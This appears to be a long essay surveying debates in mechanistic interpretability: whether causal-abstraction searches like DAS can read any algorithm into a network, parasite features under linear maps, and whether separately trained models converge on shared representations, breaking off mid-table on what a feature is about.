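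Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They note that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer and that three with as much influence as the MLP direction would be enough to change it.

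Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the copying network, they take the direction of $h_3$, which is accepted as genuine, and keep only the part that affects the output. Replacing that part gives 1.8 instead of the 5 needed to pass. But they use a vector shorter than length one, so the replacement is incomplete. Rescaling the vector to length one gives 5, and $h_3$ passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' complaint despite the error in their calculation.

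The disagreement about the copying network may be impossible to resolve. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula $x - x + x$, which we can read as copying $x$ in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the three neurons' axes would exchange the roles of the real and illusory directions. They consider GPT-2 different because a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate.

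The −8% in the table is the best evidence for their view. If the MLP layer normally passed on the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have passed on the new order. Even if the layer contains two signals that always cancel, as in $x - x + x$, and the replacement along one direction changed only one of them, those signals wouldn't explain how GPT-2 normally gets the right answer. DAS considers only linear subspaces, and a search over arbitrary functions of the activations would have far more freedom to find such matches.

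### Stricter tests, or more than one explanation

One response is to require a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues used a method called Edge Pruning to find circuits in GPT-2 from different random starts. When the circuits only had to choose the right one of two names, some pairs shared just 6% of their connections. When they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, every pair shared at least 34%. The stricter requirement increased agreement, but it also meant the circuits had to reproduce much that is unrelated to choosing between the names.

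*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned three common requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, but those discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees.

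Combining criteria doesn't always favour the clearest explanation. In the XOR network, suppose a circuit must work alone and the network must fail without it. Both two-neuron circuits fail the second requirement, because either one still works when the other is removed. The smallest circuits that pass consist of $h_4$ and any two of the other neurons. There are three such circuits, so the combined criteria exclude both simple explanations and still don't single one out. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the choice more than observation or intervention alone, but did not settle which connections belong to the circuit.

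Another response is to accept several explanations. Chen, Jin and colleagues recommend treating each circuit as one valid way of performing the task within the model. This is enough for some purposes, such as predicting a model's answers on similar inputs. It isn't enough for someone who wants to remove a capability, because another circuit may still provide it. It also isn't enough for an auditor who receives different explanations of the same model from different teams.

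Multiple explanations are a problem only if they conflict, and they conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention. The claim that GPT-2's eighth MLP layer passes on the order of the names conflicts with the claim that the layer plays no part in this, because only the first predicts that replacing the whole activation will change the answer. The two circuits in the XOR network don't conflict if each researcher claims only that their circuit is sufficient.

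Explanations at different levels can both be true. In the XOR network, "at least one input is on" follows from the number of inputs that are on, so it is a coarser description of the same neuron. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which an algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while different components carried it out. Two lists of components can therefore differ completely even when the algorithm is the same.

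Deciding when two algorithms are the same is harder. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and estimates equivalence by comparing the models' representations. This is stricter than requiring the same answers. "One without the other" and "at least one, but not both" agree on every input, but networks that implement them can represent different things before reaching the answer.

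## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an algorithm's variables along directions in a network's activations. If it could use any invertible function of the activations instead, it could in theory find every algorithm for a task in almost every network that performs the task. We would then learn nothing about how the network works from a successful search.

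### Matching an algorithm to a network

In one task from animal psychology, the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, either same or different. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Chimpanzees can learn this task, while pigeons have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair same?" and "second pair same?", and answers yes if they have the same value.

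*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that runs this algorithm. The numbers $x_1$ to $x_4$ stand for the four objects, and the first two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If the first pair matches, both neurons are zero; otherwise exactly one is positive. So "First pair same?" corresponds to whether the two neurons are equal.

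To test this, we run the network on two inputs. In the base input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. In the source input, the first pair doesn't match. We copy the values of the first two neurons from the source run into the base run. In the algorithm, the same change sets "first pair same?" to no, which makes both variables no and the answer yes. We then check whether the network's answer also becomes yes. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer, usually measured on new inputs. In a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50%.

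An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if they agree on all corresponding interventions. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* points out that this agreement alone doesn't show where the variables are in the network. Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. When the developers of DAS trained a network on the task with two pairs, they found no group of neurons that worked as the variable "first pair same?", but they did find it after rotating the activations.

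An alignment map $\phi$ generalises this rotation. It is an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. We assign some of these coordinates, $V$, to the variable, take them from the source, take the rest from the base, and convert back:

$$h^* = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_V,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The original version restricts $\phi$ to rotations, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible linear map. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. Whether that follows depends on which maps DAS can use.

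### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on $\phi$, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer
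- the network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer
- the network gives the right answer to every input.

Their proof in effect makes $\phi$ a lookup table. Suppose the task with two pairs has only four inputs, made from two objects, p and q, and the layer has two neurons. We choose the new coordinates as follows.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer | New coordinates |
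|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p, p | p, p | yes | (1, 1) |
| B | p, q | p, p | no | (2, 2) |
| C | p, p | p, q | no | (3, 3) |
| D | p, q | p, q | yes | (4, 4) |

Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read any variable from it. Let the first coordinate stand for "first pair same?". Copying it from B into A gives (2, 1), which no input produces. The algorithm's output is now no, because the first pair differs and the second doesn't. We therefore define $\phi^{-1}(2, 1)$ as some unused activation for which the network outputs no. We can define $\phi^{-1}$ the same way at each of the twelve mixed points.

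Another algorithm uses the first object itself as its variable. B and A both start with p, so copying this variable from B into A changes nothing, and the answer should stay yes. This algorithm also fits the same network if we change only the table, defining $\phi^{-1}(2, 1)$ as an unused activation for which the network answers yes.

We never run out of unused activations, because there are only countably many inputs and swaps, while the activations that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region. The argument doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which store only finitely many values, but any dataset is tiny compared with the number of possible activations in a layer.

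The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from examples. The map may be a lookup table with no pattern, and filling it in requires knowing how the network responds to every activation.

### What the searches found

Sutter, Minder and colleagues then tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks for $\phi$. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with two pairs. With rotations, the IIA dropped substantially at the third layer, which might suggest the two variables are no longer separate there. But with the flexible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. Flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

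They found the same problem in language models, using the name-completion task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. The flexible maps reached 100% even on models with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task. $\phi$ is probably solving the task itself. It can extract the names from the activation, work out the answer, and convert the result into an activation that makes the model output that answer.

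They also trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does. One algorithm checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", then combines the results with "or". The other checks "middle" and "first or last", then combines them with "and". The table shows approximate IIA from the second layer on.

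| Algorithm the network learned | Correct algorithm, rotations | Other algorithm, rotations | Either algorithm, flexible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and"s, then "or" | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| One "or", then "and" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence that flexible maps can mislead, because we know which algorithm is correct. It is weaker evidence that rotations are reliable, because training put each variable in its own set of neurons, so rotations were bound to find the correct algorithm. If training had stored the variables nonlinearly, rotations might have missed it.

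In the task with two pairs, however, IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% even with flexible maps. IIA on the training data itself was at most 55% with 1.28 million examples, but exceeded 99% with only 1,000. No two sampled inputs had the same activation, so the activations contained the necessary information. The maps probably had too little capacity to fit such a complicated function on the full dataset. An algorithm can therefore fail the test even with flexible maps, though it might have passed with a larger map.

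### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone searched neural networks for algorithms. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warms through four temperatures. If A means "at the first or third temperature" and B means "at the second or fourth", the rock goes through the same states as the program. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

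David Chalmers replied that a computer's parts must correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another as the program requires, even for inputs the computer never receives. The rock fails this test because our labels cover only one series of events. But Chalmers's requirement doesn't obviously block the newer theorem, because the lookup table also gives the right result for combinations that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. We could require the parts to be individual neurons or groups of neurons, but that would also exclude the rotated variables that DAS finds in trained networks.

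The theorem resembles Newman's objection, since both proofs copy a pattern onto any large enough set of things. Knowing the weights doesn't help, because an unrestricted map lets us decide how the variables should be related and then define them to fit.

### Do linear maps solve the problem?

Restricting the search to linear maps blocks the lookup table, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that these maps can also connect things that are unrelated in the model. Suppose one direction in a model's activations records the gender of a sentence's subject, with $g = -1$ for a man and $g = 1$ for a woman. Another direction, $n$, controls the verb, which is plural if $n$ is positive. For "The man next to the counter", both $g$ and $n$ are −1, and the model continues with "is". We now choose the coordinates

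$$u = g, \qquad v = n - 2g$$

For this sentence, $u = -1$ and $v = 1$. If we copy $u = 1$ from a sentence about a woman and keep $v = 1$, converting back gives $n = v + 2u = 3$, and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because we chose a coordinate that ties $n$ to $g$.

They found such a feature in the model Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. In the example above, rotating the two axes could raise $n$ from −1 to at most 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. But they proved that rotations alone can produce these "parasite features" under stricter conditions.

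The gender feature is implausible because the unmodified model also writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A feature for carrying the one in addition is more plausible. The same kind of map found one in Llama 3.1 8B, and changing it could turn the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other components may have compensated, but the small drop is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on the feature to add.

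The positions of unmodified activations give another clue. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations for plural subjects already lie in the region where the model writes a plural verb. For the parasite features, by contrast, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output.

A search with rotations can at least fail to find the variable it is looking for. One such search found no carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a similar search for the carry in four-digit sums succeeded on only 1.6% of new swaps in one version of a model and 12.5% in another.

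### Prediction as the test

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result. They hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps, and that if we allow every map, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. They think this minimal notion is still useful, because we can use the map to control the network. But they argue that a claim can be true in this sense yet explain very little. They judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the network will do on new inputs and after further learning.

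Suppose a child learns the task with two pairs, where the first pair is always shapes and the second is always faces. If the child uses the variable "second pair same?", we would expect them to still succeed when arrows replace the faces, but we would have no reason to expect this if they use a lookup table for faces.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that computes "first pair same?" and, separately, works out the final answer directly from all four objects. If we define "second pair same?" as whether these two results agree, we always get the right value. Many people would still deny that the circuit compares the second pair. Geiger and colleagues think we hesitate to say it does because that would be a poor explanation.

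The Pythia experiments partly support their criterion. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could share names, and the flexible maps worked on the test sentences even in random models. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with new names, the IIA was low for the random version but still perfect for the trained one. The maps for the random model apparently depended on particular names.

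Generalisation did not single out one class of maps, though. On the trained model, rotations also worked reasonably well with new names, but the flexible maps did better. If we chose maps only by how well they generalised, we would choose the flexible ones, which had also matched the wrong algorithm in the networks trained on three pairs.

Testing swaps on new inputs doesn't exclude parasite features either. The map from gender to verb number worked on new sentences, probably because both directions it joined are general features of the model. We see it fail only when we use it to predict what the model does without an intervention. IIA measures whether we can control a network through $\phi$, while Geiger and colleagues' criterion also covers what the network does by itself.

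Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of this second kind in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used rotations to find variables for five tasks, then predicted whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of the questions. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers copied the variable's value from the new question into familiar ones and checked whether the model's answers changed accordingly. If the answers did, the model was probably handling the new question in the usual way, so the researchers predicted a correct answer.

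Huang and colleagues' best method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the variables have some connection to how the models solve the tasks. But they used only rotations, so we can't tell whether flexible maps would have predicted the models' behaviour less well. They also made predictions only about new inputs, not about further learning.

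An algorithm may also describe a network well on only some inputs, which an average IIA can hide. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) divides inputs into groups within which swaps succeed in both directions. This separates the inputs that the algorithm explains fully from those it doesn't.

### Is linearity a finding or a convention?

As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the name task, the IIA of rotations rose with its accuracy, while the IIA of the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean towards concluding that the model represents the variable linearly, but say they can't justify this formally. The result could also arise because rotations are too weak to perform the task themselves and so depend on what the model has learned. Any other sufficiently weak class of maps might show the same pattern. Even the IIA of rotations sometimes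 exceeded the model's own accuracy, so rotations may also have performed part of the task.

Some networks don't store their variables linearly. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks gave each symbol a direction and recorded the symbol's position by the strength along that direction. For example, if the first position has strength 10 and the second has strength 1, the sequence "ab" becomes $10a + b$, "ba" becomes $a + 10b$, and "aa" becomes $11a$. Since a symbol lies on the same line in either position, no subspace contains only the second symbol. Someone who allowed only rotations could conclude that the network has no variable for the second symbol, even though it needs that symbol to repeat the sequence.

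Sometimes a representation seems nonlinear only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Researchers first reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by testing whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. The circle of weekdays described earlier is curved, but it lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane. Geiger and colleagues count the circle as a linear feature with several dimensions, while Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite it as evidence for nonlinear representation. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly.

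Linearity is therefore partly a finding, because searches with rotations often succeed even though they could fail. It becomes a convention when researchers refuse to count anything nonlinear as a variable. A stricter limit can also be useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that can't magnify their input, which would exclude the map from gender to verb number in the example above.

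Researchers using probes faced the same choice, because a complex probe can memorise its labels. Some tested their probes on random labels, and others weighed a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on a rule. The equivalent check for an alignment map is to repeat the search on a network with random weights and on one trained to use a different algorithm. If the search succeeds there too, success on the original network is no evidence for the proposed algorithm.

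## Do different models share the same concepts?

If separately trained models represent something in the same way, the representation is unlikely to come from one model's random starting weights and may instead reflect the world. But agreement is good evidence of this only if the models are independent. Most large models learn from much the same internet data by much the same methods, so they may agree for that reason.

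In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make an argument about networks similar to the no-miracles argument about scientific theories. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and those regularities come from the world. They conclude that the network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A researcher's account is faithful to this explanation if its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs.

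On this view, it would be a strange coincidence for many successful networks to share a representation unrelated to the world. But we can't tell from a network's success alone which regularities it has learned. The transformers trained on planetary orbits all predicted well, although some represented the force on the planet better and others the shape of its orbit.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

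*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known form of the argument. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

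They also show how images and text could lead to the same representation in an idealised world. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events produce the same ones. Some training methods teach a network to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the dot product between two observations $a$ and $b$ then approaches

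$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If they occur together five times as often as chance, the logarithm is about 1.6. Because images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, so an image network and a text network end up with the same dot products.

Real captions leave out much of what is in an image, and no image shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", to use Huh and colleagues' own example. Even in the ideal case, the dot products determine the representation only up to rotation, so complete convergence would still not determine which directions are the features.

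"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. It then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models the matching captions, and measured what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest average share was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated models.

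### What the similarity measures ignore

Every measure of similarity ignores some differences, so two representations that count as the same under a measure may still differ in those ways. Three common measures give different results for the earlier example of a network with one direction for cats and one for French.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' dot products between inputs. We put the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input, and subtract the average from each column. Then

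$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Procrustes distance scales both sets of points to the same overall size, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap, from 0 to 1.41. Linear regression measures how much of the variation in one model's activations we can predict with a linear function of the other's.

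The table compares the original network with four others, using the same four sentences as before.

| Second network | CKA | Procrustes distance | Regression, first to second | Regression, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French three times as strong | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| French only | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| French, and "both or neither" instead of cats | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

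The stretching in the second row doesn't affect the regression score, but it lowers the other two. The network in the last row can distinguish all four sentences as well as the original, but it doesn't score highly on any measure. The rotated network gets a perfect score on all three, so two networks can match perfectly even if their neurons, or their proposed features, lie along quite different axes.

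The nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used is also unaffected by rotation, and by changes in distance that leave each item's nearest neighbours the same.

### Does the agreement hold up?

A model's width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when the representations are unrelated, and some models in this comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

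Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, found the best-matching layers each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, they measured how closely each score tracked the language model's ability.

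| Measure | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes similarity as linked to performance only when it is measured by nearest neighbours.

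*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. Agreement on these links also rose with ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour agreement across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

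This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local.

They then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length cut the credit by about 60%, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but they also tracked ability less closely as the strictness increased. This supports the view that distances match less well across models than neighbours do.

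Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be the other vehicles. In a much larger collection, its neighbours in a vision model might be cars in the same pose, while its neighbours in a language model might be captions that mention the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of models for the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. Agreement between images and text stayed stable when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection.

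Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between language and vision models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few large directions of variation, agreement at that point was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models. On a measure that compares the full ranking of distances, it was only 51% to 58%.

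They also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. The strongest recent models, as judged by tests of reasoning and knowledge, didn't continue the upward trend in agreement with vision models. The trend partly continued when they judged strength by two measures closer to next-word prediction.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

Two models' embeddings, the vectors they produce for whole texts, may look unrelated because their axes differ. If both models embedded enough of the same texts, we could learn a translation from the pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that we can sometimes learn one without any pairs. Its method, vec2vec, learns from one model's embeddings of a million texts and the other's embeddings of a million different texts.

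The translator passes both kinds of embedding through a shared space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make the two indistinguishable. A translator could still produce realistic embeddings of the wrong texts, so the method also requires that translating an embedding there and back returns the original, and that translation roughly preserves the dot products between the embeddings of different texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement for one pair of models, none of the translated embeddings matched the right text.

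With the full method, they translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the closest match among 8,192 candidates. For the five text models in their main test, the closest match was correct 82% to 100% of the time. The cosine similarity between the translation and the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

Three of the models had started from the same pretrained network, BERT. Among these three, one model's embeddings could be used as another's without translation and still match the right text at least 99% of the time. Their agreement came at least partly from this shared starting point. The other pairs are better evidence, because vec2vec succeeded even though their untranslated embeddings matched almost no texts.

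But on medical records, which were unlike the training texts, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, were right between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several runs.

The successes bear on Newman's objection because they show that structure can sometimes determine which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. Objects can be matched to a simple pattern, such as a line, in many ways, but the similarities among thousands of texts form such an irregular pattern that usually only one matching fits well. But this matches whole texts, not features. If we rotated one model's axes, the translator could learn to undo the rotation and would work just as well.

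### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Two models can also solve a task the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva try to detect this without working out either model's algorithm. They count two interpretations as close if every network that implements one lies near some network that implements the other.

The researchers can't list every implementation, so they generate a sample. They start with the circuit for the task in each model and alter components outside it, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether two variants of the first model resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the second, and repeat the check with the roles reversed. If the models share an algorithm, each check should succeed about half the time, which gives a final score, called congruity, of 1. If they don't,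 both checks should nearly always succeed, which gives a congruity of 0.

Their theorems connect this to the distance between representations, $d_{\text{repr}}$, which they measure by linear regression in both directions. Leaving out several error terms, the distance between the interpretations satisfies

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2$$

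Here $L$ limits how much a small change to a circuit can alter the representation, and each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If an interpretation is as vague as "gives the right answer", its implementations can be very far apart. The upper bound is then so loose that similar representations are almost no evidence of whether the interpretations match.

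The first test of the method used transformers programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers were a reordering of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each had 100 implementations. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

On the name-completion task, models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, depending on the family, while GPT-2 models compared with Pythia models scored 0.13. This was expected, because earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. However, the families also differ in training data and design, and either could have lowered the score. The hand-programmed models are better evidence because their algorithms are known and their architectures varied.

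The method also depends on finding the right circuit. GPT-2 has several circuits that can complete names, so a component outside one of them may still help the model do the task. Altering that component could change the algorithm the method is supposed to preserve.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables. They use probability theory to ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

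Suppose the agents observe the two halves of a long text, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A variable can meet two conditions:

- mediation: once we know the variable, one half tells us nothing more about the other
- redundancy: either half is enough to work out the variable.

A variable that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. The theorem is that if one agent's variable $\Lambda$ is redundant and the other agent's variable $M$ mediates, then $\Lambda$ is a function of $M$.

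To see why, let $\Lambda$ be the text's language, which we can tell from either half. Suppose we knew $M$ but still couldn't tell whether the text was in English or French. Reading the first half would then tell us the language of the second, so the halves would still be related even once we knew $M$. But $M$ is supposed to account for everything that relates them, so it must determine the language.

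The result also holds approximately:

$$H(\Lambda \mid M) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid M) + H(\Lambda \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains once we know $M$. The first term on the right measures how far $M$ falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far $\Lambda$ falls short of redundancy. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable is a function of the other's.

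The theorem gives a better reason to expect agreement than two models' good performance does, because it specifies which variables they must share. It doesn't assume that the models have the same architecture. But a function can be arbitrarily complicated, so the theorem guarantees shared information rather than shared features. Suppose each half of a text reveals whether the text is in a given language and whether it is about cats. Each half then also reveals whether the text has both features or neither. All three variables are redundant, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer "about cats" to "both or neither".

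We also can't assume that real networks meet the conditions. Separately trained models don't make exactly the same predictions, and nobody has shown that a language model's activations at a given layer account for everything that relates one part of a text to another.

### The same picture from different parts

Matching outputs are much weaker evidence about a network's internals than these arguments might suggest. Koepke and colleagues cite *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks to draw the same pictures using ordinary gradient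 descent.

For one of the pictures, a skull, changing a single weight in the network from Picbreeder could open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull, whereas changing single weights in the trained network tended to distort several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured, because the network computes one thing in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes together things that could vary separately.

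These experiments don't refute the Platonic hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues expect convergence in networks that have to do many tasks, and drawing one picture puts few constraints on a network. The Picbreeder networks are also unusual, because people guided their evolution and the pictures they chose may have favoured well-organised networks. It is unclear how far large models have the same problem, but identical behaviour isn't enough to establish that two networks are built from the same parts.

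### How independent are the models?

Models tend to agree most when they have the most in common. Embeddings from models derived from BERT were sometimes interchangeable without translation. Models trained on the same kind of data still agreed on which items were close neighbours among millions, while image and text models agreed mainly on broad categories. Some of that broad agreement may arise because people choose both what to photograph and what to mention in a caption.

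Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that different models share structure but deny that this structure must be fundamental to reality. They point out that the word for "dragon" is close to words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese embeddings. Dragons don't exist, and the embeddings are similar because people write about dragons in similar ways. They also suggest that shared structure could come from the embedding algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth.

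Not all of these explanations threaten interpretability. A researcher who wants to know what a model represents may be satisfied to find a concept that the model learned from human writing, even if, like "dragon", it refers to nothing real. A similarity that comes from the training algorithm is more worrying, because it could appear in every model without corresponding to anything in the data.

Changing one shared factor at a time can help separate these possibilities. In a 2015 experiment described by Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. The combined network still performed well when one network had been trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places, so the agreement didn't depend on training with the same photographs. But the map could rotate and stretch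 the activations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether both networks used the same features.

To show that models share individual features, we need agreement about individual units. Amil Dravid and colleagues found some in 2023, when they identified "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. Rotating the activations would usually destroy such a match, so it is better evidence for shared features than a high CKA score, which rotation doesn't change. The evidence would be stronger if interventions on the matching neurons had the same effects in models trained on different data. Without evidence of this kind, agreement between models mostly supports claims about relations, such as that the models represent texts about cats as closer to texts about dogs than to texts about tax. It doesn't establish that any of the models has a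 separate variable for cats.

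## Does structure settle what a feature is about?

Even if researchers find a variable that a network uses, and find the same variable in other models, they still have to work out what it is about. In the earlier example, the French coordinate could be about the French language, accented letters or a readership in France, because the three always occurred together in the corpus.

New texts can separate them.

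| New text | In French? | Accented letters? | For readers in France? |
|---|---|---|---|
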